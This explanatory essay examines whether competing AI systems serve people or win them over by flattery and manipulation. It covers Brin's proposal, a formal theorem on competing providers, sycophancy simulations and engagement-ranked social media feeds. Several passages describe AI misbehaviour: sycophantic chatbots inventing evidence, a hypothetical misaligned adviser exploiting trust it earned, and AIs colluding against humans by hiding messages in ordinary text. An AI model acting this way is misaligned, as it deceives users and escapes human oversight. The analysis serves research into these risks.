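# When competing AI systems win people over by manipulation rather than by serving them

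## The argument that rival AIs may win people over without serving them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. No known method guarantees this for very capable systems, and some writers have looked to competition for protection instead. They imagine several powerful AI systems, none far ahead of the rest, in a world where people still decide which system gets money, access to data or authority to act. Each system then depends on human favour, meaning whatever a person gives that lets one system beat another, such as a vote, a click, a purchase, a subscription, a return visit or trust in its advice. A system that treats people badly would lose favour to a rival that treats them better, so people would be protected even if nobody had made the systems kind. Adam Smith's baker likewise bakes for his own profit, but he has to serve his customers well because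 they can buy from another baker.

The objection to this hope is that rival AIs do need people's favour, but can also win it by flattering them, exploiting their weaknesses or keeping them at the screen. People can reward all of this without being any better off. Competition would then select for skill at winning people over, and how much people benefited would depend on how often the AIs that won them over were also the ones that helped them.

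### Rivals as one another's police

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), the science-fiction writer David Brin sets out a detailed version of the hope that rival AIs will keep each other in check. He argues that human societies have only ever restrained powerful cheats by making them compete under rules, as in markets, science, democracy, courts and sports. Under his proposal, each capable AI system would have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and would earn memory, processing power or physical resources for reporting rivals that misbehave. People and institutions would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity. Brin expects this rivalry to address Yuval Noah Harari's fear of mass manipulation by persuasive machines, because other machines with the same skills would detect and expose the manipulators. He does not promise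 that the plan will work, but he thinks nothing else could.

On his blog, Brin (2023) also agreed with a reader that competition among AIs needs rules and referees. This concedes more than it seems to, because somebody has to judge the AIs' accusations against each other. If the judge is a person who cannot follow the technical dispute, the reward goes to the AI with the more convincing accusation, even if it is false.

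Other defenders argue that most claims can eventually be checked, so an adviser that misleads people gets a bad reputation and loses customers. But two advisers might agree on everything that anyone can check within three months and still disagree about what happens in five years. Competition also has a mathematical defense in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which proves that competing providers can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned one would if some weighted average of their goals comes close to the user's own. This assumption, called market alignment, can hold even if no single provider's goals are close to the user's.

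Critics on AI safety forums have raised the worry that the rivals would join forces. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates this with a story. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe, and a clever member of the tribe tries to decide which one wins by selling local knowledge to whichever promises protection. The plan fails because the two nations talk to each other far more often, and with more shared context, than either talks to the tribe. Both see the scheme coming, whichever one the tribe approaches gets a better offer from the other, and they settle at the tribe's expense. Very capable AIs might coordinate even better, by inspecting each other's code, hiding messages in ordinary text, or predicting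 each other's choices because they reason alike. A commenter under the post replied that AIs with at least some concern for people would form a coalition centred on humanity, much as the Allies gathered around democracy in the Second World War.

The objection that rival AIs may win people's favour without serving them does not depend on the AIs colluding. It applies even if they always compete and never communicate, so a defender who could rule out collusion would still have to answer it.

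### When favour and benefit come apart

A person's real interests are what they would judge to be good for them if they were informed and had thought it over, which may differ from what they choose in the moment. Service means winning favour by advancing those interests. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into taking a medicine they need is both persuading and serving the patient. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them good reasons.

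Two practices recur in this debate. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Engagement optimisation is adjusting a system to raise measured use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. It can become manipulative, but heavy use alone does not prove manipulation. People stay with the big internet platforms partly because they value the service, and *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) does not count that as manipulation. It takes a different view when Alphabet and Meta let people use their accounts to sign in to other websites, if those people are unaware of the tracking involved. The two cases differ in how people would react if they knew the facts.

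Liesl Yearsley, who had sold the technology herself, made an early version of this objection. She ran Cognea, whose platform tens of thousands of developers used to build virtual agents, from 2007 until 2014, the year IBM Watson acquired it. In a 2017 article in MIT Technology Review, *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she wrote that people talked to these agents for longer than to human support staff doing the same job, and volunteered secrets, even passwords. By her account, Cognea got every behavioural change it wanted, and could double sales or take users from a few seconds of interaction to an hour or more a day.

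She therefore argues that a company "will win" if its AI gets a user to think of ordering pizza when the AI could have bought vegetables for a cheaper and healthier meal. She says the same of a company that gets people addicted to spending 30 hours a week with a "perfect" companion that never resists abuse.

These figures are a founder's recollections. Yearsley names no product and no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the doubling came from manipulation rather than from a sales agent that was always available and knew the catalogue. Her essay is better evidence about motive. She says the pressure comes from the capital markets, where large technology companies raise the value of their shares by increasing traffic and consumption, and she thinks those companies have no bad intentions. Cognea resisted this pressure a little by writing rules into its systems to keep users' behaviour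 moving in a positive direction, and by building agents for free that acted as health or relationship coaches.

A later forum essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that developers who naively train or select models using approval signals, such as ratings, votes and thumbs up, will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions, even if nobody set out to build a persuader. In the essay's middle scenario, assistants get their best feedback on contentious questions by giving compelling arguments for the user's current position and straw-man versions of the other side. Users also come to trust an assistant because it is right about everyday matters they can check. They then turn to it on matters they can't check, let it filter their news, and end up locked in to the product.

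The essay's technical argument is that persuasion is easy to practise. A developer can run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users, and quickly learn which version sold more or kept people using it longer. It may take years to find out whether those people were better off, and perhaps nobody is keeping a record.

The essay gives several reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, since being easily manipulated would have been a disadvantage. Political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. What people say right after a conversation is also a poor guide to what they believe or will do. The essay puts a 15% chance on highly persuasive AI arriving at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each on a moderately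 persuasive companion and a moderately persuasive assistant, but warns that the numbers are "very made-up". Researchers have since measured the persuasive power of models directly. But the objection requires only a small persuasive advantage, since that is enough in a close contest.

### Three kinds of competitor

The word "rival" covers three different things, and the available remedies differ between them.

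A firm whose model is its product competes for revenue, and people run it. They can find out what the model does to customers and change it, as Cognea did, although they may lose money if a competitor does not do the same. They are also subject to the law.

Selecting whichever model scores best can produce manipulative models even if nobody wants to manipulate anyone. A developer might show users answers from a hundred versions of a model, keep the version with the most votes, make a hundred variants of it, and repeat. If users even slightly prefer answers that praise them, flattery can build up over the rounds, even if the developer dislikes flattery and the models have no goal of winning. The remedy is to change the score, which requires somebody to notice what it leaves out.

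An AI pursuing its own goals is a more speculative competitor, and a harder one to deal with. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician with an AI adviser. The adviser flags problems with an infrastructure bill, but the politician dismisses them. The state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapses. The AI then spends hours helping to limit the damage, and from then on the politician listens when it objects. Later, the politician faces a decision that rests on the adviser's word. Thinking it over alone may leave the politician very uncertain, and the politician will probably fall back on the adviser with the best record.

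In that story, the AI serves people well until the last step. It beats worse advisers fairly and exploits the trust it earned only afterwards. It would still have won a contest that rewarded service perfectly, so for this competitor, winning people's favour and benefiting them diverge only after the contest is over.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how an honest contest can produce the result that the critics fear. All of its numbers are invented for illustration. Each AI has 10 units of effort to divide between service, *s*, and charm, *p*, where charm is whatever makes an answer attractive without making it more useful. The user cannot see the split and picks the AI with the higher score:

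score = √*s* + *w*√*p*

The user's benefit, however, is only √*s*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The weight *w* is how strongly charm affects the user's choice. Charm has no effect at *w* = 0 and as strong an effect as service at *w* = 1.

If *w* = 0.5 and every AI at first spends all 10 units on service, each scores √10, or about 3.16. If one of them then moves a single unit into charm, its score rises to √9 + 0.5 × √1 = 3.5 and it takes every user, but the benefit it gives them falls from 3.16 to 3. Its rivals must copy it or go further. The AIs stop shifting effort when moving more would no longer raise their scores, which happens where the two slopes match: 1/(2√*s*) = *w*/(2√*p*). This gives *p* = *w*²*s*, and because service (*s*) and charm (*p*) add up to 10, *s* = 10/(1 + *w*²).

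| Pull of charm, *w* | Service, *s* | Charm, *p* | Winning score | User's benefit, √*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7.07 | 1.41 |

A rival that devotes everything to service scores 3.16 and loses in all three cases, narrowly at *w* = 0.5 and badly at *w* = 2. A rival that devotes everything to charm also loses (at *w* = 2 it scores 6.32 against 7.07), so winning still requires some service. Having three or thirty competitors instead of two doesn't change the winning split.

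So the outcome depends on *w*, which reflects the user's situation as much as the AI. It should fall when people can check an answer, compare experiences, or judge an adviser after a month rather than immediately. Brin's proposal that rival AIs denounce one another and the appeal to reputation are both, in effect, ways to lower *w*.

### Monopolists can manipulate too

Without competition, an AI only has to score high enough that the user does not give up on it. If that score is 2 and *w* = 1, the AI can reach it with the least effort by providing one unit of service and one of charm. This takes 2 units of effort, while service alone would take 4. The proportion of charm to service is the same as under competition, but the user's benefit is 1, less than half of the 2.24 that competition produced. Finding charm throughout a competitive market therefore does not show that a single provider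 would serve users better.

Real monopolies have the same slack. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) points out that a platform without rivals, such as Google before Bing, can attract users with any reasonably acceptable quality of service. The paper also explains that competition may disappoint because a recommendation service's quality depends partly on how much data it gets from its users, and rivals that divide the users between them may each learn less.

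The invented example favors competition in one respect, because charm in it only wastes effort. If each unit of charm also did the user harm worth 0.4, then at *w* = 1 the contest would leave the user with 2.24 − 2 = 0.24 and the monopolist would leave the user with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, reversing the ranking. Whether competition helps can therefore depend on whether charm only wastes effort or also harms the user, as a compulsive habit would.

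Legal scholars have had a similar argument about dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reports that they disagree about the cause. Some blame concentration, arguing that when a handful of platforms dominate, customers have few viable alternatives and the market cannot correct itself. Others blame fiercer competition, arguing that companies have to exploit their customers' biases, or "phish for phools", to avoid being displaced by competitors that will.

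Rivalry can also push two firms in different directions. In a model from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a competitor of Instagram switches to extremely addictive content, which makes each session longer but repels users, so they start fewer sessions. Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, and may give up so much profit that its usage ends up higher than before. Higher usage doesn't prove that Instagram's users are better off, however.

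What a verdict on competition needs is a sum with both sides filled in. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), a model of platforms competing to supply recommendations, has a convenient way to write it:

change in the user's welfare = gain − distortion

The gain is how much better off the user would be with access to more platforms than with only the original one, if the user's choice weighed each platform's reports at their true worth. The distortion is how much the platforms' strategic reporting reduces that gain. In the invented example at *w* = 1, with harmless charm, a user who could see through charm would get 3.16 from the contest instead of 1 from the monopolist, a gain of 2.16. Charm reduces this by 0.93, leaving a net improvement of about 1.24. Evidence of manipulation is evidence about the distortion, but an argument against competition has to show that the distortion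 exceeds the gain.

### Five questions for any case

Cases in which AI systems compete for people's favour differ so much that a common set of questions helps to compare them.

1. Who competes? It may be firms, versions of a model in a selection process, or AIs with goals of their own.
2. What favour do they win? A vote on a website costs the voter almost nothing. A monthly subscription, or trust in medical advice, costs a good deal more to give wrongly.
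3. How did anyone measure the person's real interests? Satisfaction at the end of a chat will not do, because charm raises it too. Better measures include whether the advice was correct, or what people think of their choice later on.
4. Did rivalry itself make things worse? Answering this takes a comparison with weaker rivalry or none. A company that manipulates its customers and happens to have competitors does not supply one.
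5. What corrected the problem, if anything did? It could be the firm's own second thoughts, public complaint or a law. If customers left for a rival that served them better, the case counts in favour of the original hope.

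## A proof that competition can serve the user, and the assumptions it needs

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves that, under certain assumptions, competing AI providers can serve a user almost as well as a single provider that fully shared her goals. This is the strongest formal case for competition. The proof is correct, so the disagreement is about whether its assumptions fit real users and companies.

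### One persuader, then two

The theorem builds on Bayesian persuasion, a model that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way. The sender chooses and commits to a rule for turning what it knows into messages, and the receiver sees the rule. She uses it to update her beliefs after each message by Bayes' theorem (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence), then does whatever looks best for her. The sender can't deceive her about how it chooses its messages, but it can still gain by deciding how much she learns.

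The paper's appendix has a courtroom example. A judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. She scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and she acquits if guilt and innocence seem equally likely. A defence lawyer who knows the truth commits to reporting "innocent" for every innocent client and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so she acquits. The lawyer wins acquittals for two-thirds of the defendants, although only one-third are innocent. Without the lawyer's reports, the judge would have convicted everybody and had the same average score, 5/3.

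A prosecutor alone with this judge would tell her nothing, because she convicts anyway. The prosecutor scores 2 when the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 when she convicts an innocent one and 0 when she acquits. The defence scores 2 when the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 when she acquits a guilty one and 0 when she convicts. If both lawyers are present but each behaves as though the other were absent, the judge still averages 5/3, since the prosecutor adds no information. The prosecutor then averages only 2/3, but could get 4/3 by revealing the truth about every defendant, because the judge would convict all the guilty ones. Once the prosecutor does so, the judge averages 2, the most she can get. Hearing a second biased source helped the judge only once one source reacted to the other.

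Economists had already shown that competing senders can end up revealing everything, but under narrower assumptions that the newer theorem doesn't need. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui (2020) assumed senders with exactly opposed interests, and their result applies only if the receiver's best action is different in every possible state of the world. Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) assumed that each sender had some chance of sharing the receiver's goals completely.

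### The game and the guarantee

A user chooses an action *a*, such as which drug to prescribe. The result also depends on a fact about the world, *y*, such as the patient's illness. Her benefit is *u*(*a*, *y*), a number between 0 and 1, and each of the *k* providers has its own payoff, *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*). The function *u* represents the user's real interests. The theorem takes *u* as given, but anyone studying an actual product has to find a way to measure it.

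Market alignment, the assumption about a weighted average of the providers' goals, can now be stated exactly. There are weights *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the world

|*q*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *q*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

The number *ε* is the largest gap between the average and the user's benefit. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to calculate them or act on them.

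The paper analyses several versions of the game. The one described below, in which the user picks a single provider, needs the fewest assumptions.

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which in practice means a deployed model with its safety settings.
2. The user works out how much she would benefit on average from each provider and picks the best one. The paper compares this to an employer who signs a contract with one company after a trial period.
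3. She talks to that provider's model and acts on what she learns.
4. Everyone receives a payoff from her action, including the providers she passed over.

The providers' rules are in equilibrium when no provider could do better for itself by changing its own rules while the others keep theirs. Let *V*\* be what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider. By Theorem 6, she gets at least *V*\* − 2*ε* in every equilibrium. For example, if *V*\* is 0.9 and *ε* is 0.02, she gets at least 0.86.

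To prove this, suppose that she gets some lower amount *V* in equilibrium. Any provider could drop its current rule and adopt the one that a perfectly aligned provider would use. She would then pick that provider, because *V*\* is more than she is getting now, and the result would be the same whichever provider had made the switch. In equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so none of them can prefer that result to the present one. The weighted average of their payoffs therefore can't be higher after a switch than before it. By market alignment, this average is at least *V*\* − *c* − *ε* after a switch, and at most *V* − *c* + *ε* before. So

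*V*\* − *ε* ≤ *V* + *ε*

which means that *V* is at least *V*\* − 2*ε* after all, contradicting the starting point. If the user were doing badly, at least one provider would gain by treating her better.

The paper also simulates small markets with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the bound, and sometimes only matched it. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome.

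### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults medical models from drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better, but also wants them to take its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, A and B. Half the patients need A's drug and half need B's, and the doctor can't tell which patients need which. Using invented numbers, say the right drug is worth 0.4 to her and the wrong one 0.2. Each company gets the same value she does, plus 0.3 whenever she prescribes its drug.

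| Patient and prescription | Doctor's benefit | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A, gets A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Needs A, gets B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Needs B, gets A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Needs B, gets B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

Company A would prefer that everybody be prescribed drug A, and company B would prefer drug B. But the average payoff is always the doctor's benefit plus 0.15, so *ε* is zero and the theorem guarantees her the full 0.4.

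Competition gets her there through bidding, much as shops undercut each other's prices. If both models recommend their own company's drug to every patient, the doctor gets 0.3 from either. If she uses A's model, company B also gets 0.3. B can win her by recommending drug A to a tenth of the patients who need it, which raises her benefit to 0.31 and B's own payoff to almost 0.6. Company A can then win her back with slightly better advice, and so on until both models are honest.

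The biases cancel because the doctor always prescribes exactly one drug, so one company or the other always collects the 0.3. Suppose instead that some patients need no drug. The average bonus is 0.15 when she prescribes something and zero when she doesn't, and any weights that keep A and B balanced leave that difference in place. Both companies would rather sell a drug than have the patient sent home, so they don't compete over whether she prescribes one.

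The user's time can be a shared interest of this kind. Suppose the doctor can also book an extra hour with an AI model to discuss each patient. The hour leaves her 0.1 better off in 60% of cases and 0.1 worse off in the rest, and she can't tell which cases are which. Each company gains 0.2 from every hour she books, whichever model she spends it with, because the habit makes doctors buy more AI products in general. Any average of the companies' gains is therefore also 0.2, and even the best choice of the constant *c* leaves *ε* at 0.1.

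A perfectly aligned provider would give the doctor 0.46 (0.4 from the right drugs and 0.06 from the right hours), so the theorem now guarantees her only 0.26. That guarantee is worthless, because she could get 0.32 without consulting anyone, by giving every patient drug A and booking every hour.

In this example she can do badly, which doesn't follow from the guarantee being worthless. Suppose both models are honest about drugs but silent about which hours she needs, so she books them all. If one company told her which to skip, each skipped hour would add 0.1 to its payoff through her benefit and take away 0.2 in lost time. It couldn't make up the loss by steering more prescriptions to its own drug, because it would lose her before it broke even. So both stay silent, and she loses 0.04 per patient compared with honest advice. Competition can also sustain the good outcome, but doesn't ensure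 it. If both companies were already honest about the hours, neither could gain by going silent alone, because she would use the other.

A third drug company with the same interest in her time would not help, but a health insurer might. If an insurer that lost 0.4 on every extra hour also offered a model, the three interests would average out to zero and the full guarantee would return. To help the user, a new provider needs an interest that conflicts with those of the existing ones.

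The paper has a second argument for market alignment, in which each developer tries to give its model the user's goals but misses in its own random way. With enough models, the errors average out. But by the paper's formula, it takes about 1,660 independent models to be 95% sure of this when there are ten possible actions, ten states of the world and an *ε* of 0.05. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case, but no number of models will average out a mistake that all developers make in the same direction.

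The paper's experiments on this point are encouraging but limited. One experiment used 100 rephrasings of a prompt asking a language model to rate films as an average viewer would. The best weighted mix of the 100 predicted real people's ratings with about 71% less error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. For moral judgements, where another prompt to the same language model stood in for the human, the reduction was about 52%. These are average errors over many items, whereas the theorem needs a close match for every action and state. The experiments also didn't include prompts from a company that profited from the viewer's attention.

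### Whether the user can tell who serves her

In the first step of the proof, a provider that switches to the most helpful rule wins the user. If switching didn't win her, the provider would have no reason to switch. This step therefore requires the user to choose a provider by the benefit she actually gets rather than by how pleasant or convincing the conversation was.

Small mistakes do limited damage. Suppose her estimate of what each provider is worth to her is never off by more than *η*. A provider that offers her more than 2*η* above what she gets now will still win her, and the same proof then guarantees her *V*\* minus the larger of 2*ε* and 2*η*. But charm can make *η* large enough for the most helpful provider to lose, as in the invented contest between service and charm. Experiments are needed to measure how far people's choices depart from their benefit in practice.

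*Emergent Alignment via Competition* acknowledges in its closing discussion that the user must form correct beliefs from what she hears and act on them optimally. It calls for protocols that work without such "computationally implausible behavior".

The theorem also assumes that talking to a model changes only the user's beliefs about the world, not what she wants. A student may start using a model because she wants to write better essays and, after a term in which it has written them for her, want only to have them finished. The model then serves her new goal very well, even though it failed her original one. The theorem can be applied to either goal, but if it is applied to the new one, a provider can meet the guarantee by getting her to want less, so the guarantee protects her poorly.

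The theorem also assumes that providers care about what the user does and want to be picked only so they can influence it. The paper contrasts this with AI debate, a training method in which two AIs argue and each tries only to be declared the winner. Real companies also earn money when people pick them, but this alone doesn't invalidate the result. Suppose the user pays a fee to the provider she picks. If a provider she passed over switches to the helpful rule, it gains the fee on top of everything else. If the provider she already uses switches, it keeps its fee, so the proof still works.

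The companies' wish to win users can even remove an interest they share. If only the company whose model the doctor uses profits from her extra hours, the other company can win her by telling her which ones to skip. It then earns 0.2 on each hour she still books, instead of nothing. This works only if she notices that the new advice is better. If she can't tell, or if she enjoys the unnecessary hours, the same fee goes to whichever company pleases her most, which makes the wish to win dangerous.

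The last assumption is that the providers commit to their rules before she chooses, and keep to them. This fairly describes a model with fixed weights, but not the politician's adviser that gives good advice for years and exploits the trust at the end, or a company that changes its model after the customer has signed. The paper notes that AI agents which change over time may need a different theory.

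### Many users with different goals

Four of the theorem's five authors have since extended it to a market with many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can tailor a model to each user with providers that must give everyone the same one.

The result also holds when providers tailor their models to each user. It requires a weak form of market alignment, in which each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one per user, and each user's benefit is close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. Every user then gets close to what a perfectly aligned provider could give her using the information all the providers share, because if one user were doing badly, some provider could improve its advice to her without changing what anyone else hears.

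With one shared model, the guarantee can fail completely. In a version of the paper's example, two users must each pick the correct answer from 100 options. A right answer is worth 1 to a user, and giving up is worth 0.05. Both providers know the answer. The first gains 1/4 if user 1 gets it right and 3/4 if user 2 gives up, and the second has the same preferences with the users swapped. Each provider would like to inform only one user, but the other user hears anything it tells her. Both providers therefore say nothing and gain 3/4 each. Both users give up and get 0.05, although either provider could have given each of them 1 by sharing the answer.

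Existing users may also lose their guarantee when a new user arrives if they all share a model, whereas tailored models preserve it whatever the newcomer wants. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which a provider tells its only user everything, giving her a benefit of 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would prefer to keep uninformed, so it stops telling either of them anything, and the first user's benefit drops to 2/3.

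They also checked the assumptions against American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted mixes of the models' answers matched each group better than any single model did, and the fit improved with more models, although some groups, such as very conservative respondents, were consistently harder to match. The models were not competing for users in this test. It shows that existing models have varied opinions, but not that the companies behind them have conflicting interests in what users do.

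Personalisation helps in this theory because the users can't be charmed. A company that knows a user well enough to give her the advice she needs also knows what she likes to hear. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single sender uses private messages to exploit each receiver separately, and they credit competition with preventing this. But their users choose providers by true expected benefit, as the doctor does.

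### When a careful reasoner meets a flatterer

Careful reasoning doesn't fully protect a user who is unsure what kind of chatbot she is talking to. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. She starts out 50% confident that the claim is true. In each round she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice one she believes more strongly. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one of them.

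An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues made the simulated chatbot sycophantic in a fixed share of its replies and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each share from 0 to 100%. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

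When the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, this almost never happens if she is right. It happens significantly more often if a tenth of the replies are sycophantic, and in half of the conversations if all of them are. The sycophantic chatbot supports whichever opinion she voices, so if she happens to voice the wrong one early on, she becomes more confident in it and voices it more often. A chatbot that makes up evidence at random misleads her less often, because the made-up evidence doesn't depend on her opinions.

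Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A chatbot that reports only true evidence can still choose evidence that suits the user, and this selection alone raised the error rate.

Warning the user helped more. In this version, she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and inferred from the conversation how sycophantic this one was. Her error rate was much lower at every level of sycophancy. It was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, but it fell when the share was 60% or more, since constant agreement is easy to spot. The chatbot that stuck to true evidence misled a warned user more than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

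Bayes' rule limits how often the warned user can go wrong. She starts at even odds and goes wrong only if she reaches odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the falsehood. If she understands the chatbot correctly, evidence that misleading can turn up in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered equally likely at the start. The unwarned user goes wrong in one conversation in two at the worst level, so the warning helps a great deal. But few real users could make these calculations, and Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny rate affects many people when hundreds of millions use chatbots.

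The simulation has only one chatbot, so it doesn't test competition directly, but it is relevant to the step in the proof where the better provider wins the user. The unwarned user assumes every chatbot is impartial, so she would see no reason to switch to one that really was. The warned user estimates how sycophantic her chatbot is and could leave based on that estimate. Such warnings may therefore do more good in a market with an honest alternative than in the simulation.

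### Letting an AI agent choose

If people are poor judges of the AIs competing for them, they might let an AI agent that charm doesn't affect choose for them. In theory this works well for prices. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) proves that if a buyer calculates every price exactly and ignores how the seller words it, a complicated price description never wins a seller extra sales. If writing one costs even a little, no seller will do it. For such a buyer, the pull of charm, *w*, is zero.

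Real AI buyers make mistakes, and sellers can adapt to those mistakes. In Ning's simulated market, two sellers offer subscriptions, and each chooses one of three markups and one of three ways of describing its fees, from plain to convoluted. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then buys one of the subscriptions or neither. In one version of the buyer, the model turns the contracts into expressions to calculate, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic and picks the better deal. In another, the model sees the correct total prices and makes the choice itself.

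On a fixed set of offers, the buyer with the calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time and the buyer with the correct totals did so 68.57% of the time. Ning then worked out which combinations of prices and descriptions would be stable if sellers facing each buyer pursued their own profit. In the stable outcome that was worst for the consumer, the more accurate buyer left her with less, a surplus (what the purchase was worth to her minus its costs) of 32.92 units compared with 53.06 from the less accurate buyer.

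Accuracy can be misleading because it reflects how often a buyer makes mistakes but not how serious they are. In Ning's example, one buyer picks an option worth 100 nine times out of ten and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 90. Another picks it only eight times out of ten but otherwise gets an option worth 99, for an average of 99.8. Sellers add to the problem because they care about whether a buyer's mistakes happen where the profit is high.

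The reversal is uncertain. When Ning recalculated the stable outcomes on resampled sets of contracts, the advantage of the less accurate buyer ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 units, which includes zero. The advantage was clearer in a second test, which fixed the sellers' behaviour using 32 contract scenarios and applied it to 16 others. There it was 25.51 units, with an interval from 10.69 to 42.08. Both results come from one small model in an artificial market, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes for sellers to exploit. But they show that a test on a fixed menu can't establish how well an AI chooser will protect anyone once the sellers know how it chooses.

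Choosing an adviser is also harder than choosing a subscription. Ning told the buyer what each service was worth to the consumer, so it only had to read the contracts and compare them. An agent that picks among AI advisers would have to know what is good for the user, which is what she was struggling to judge. If it learns this from her ratings and return visits, it will also learn her weakness for flattery. The agent is a product too, so companies would compete to get her to adopt theirs.

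The idea is more promising where somebody keeps records of outcomes. An agent working for the doctor could run every company's model on thousands of past patients whose outcomes she already knows, and drop any model that favours its sponsor's drug. The theorem assumes she can do this evaluation herself. There are no such records for someone who wants advice about a marriage, or an evening's company.

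## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

The proof that competition serves users assumes that people choose providers by how much they benefit. For years, social media companies have competed for users by using machine learning to increase clicks, replies and viewing time. They measure these rather than how much users benefit. Leaked company documents, an audit by outside researchers and a jury trial have revealed a good deal about the results.

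### How a platform ranks a feed

To rank a feed, a platform uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching for each post it could show her. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results to give the post a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

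The weights matter as much as the predictions. The television station KEYT published the weights for the first half of 2018, which Facebook had recorded in an internal note. A "like" was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 points, and a "significant" comment (about five words or more) 30 points. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only through a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

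Suppose that a platform uses these weights to choose between two posts, with invented predictions for one user:

| Predicted response | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Heated political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40%, so 0.40 | 5%, so 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10%, so 0.50 | 10%, so 0.50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2%, so 0.60 | 8%, so 2.40 |
| Score | | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The political post ranks first, although she is eight times as likely to "like" the photo. If she would be arguing with strangers, the political post's score drops to 0.89 and the photo ranks first. But the formula doesn't distinguish a comment written in pleasure from one written in disgust. CBS News reported that Facebook users who commented to complain about a post didn't know that the system counted this as meaningful engagement and would show them more posts like it.

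### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook adopted this formula to try to serve its users better. In January 2018, Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would favour posts that started conversations between people who cared about each other. Facebook would also stop using time spent as a measure of success, Axios reported in *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018). Facebook had also surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, who said that whom they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction, according to the television station KVIA.

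Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal company documents, reports that Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. An employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

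The change worked by Facebook's commercial measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as expected, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. Yet many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed that summer said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

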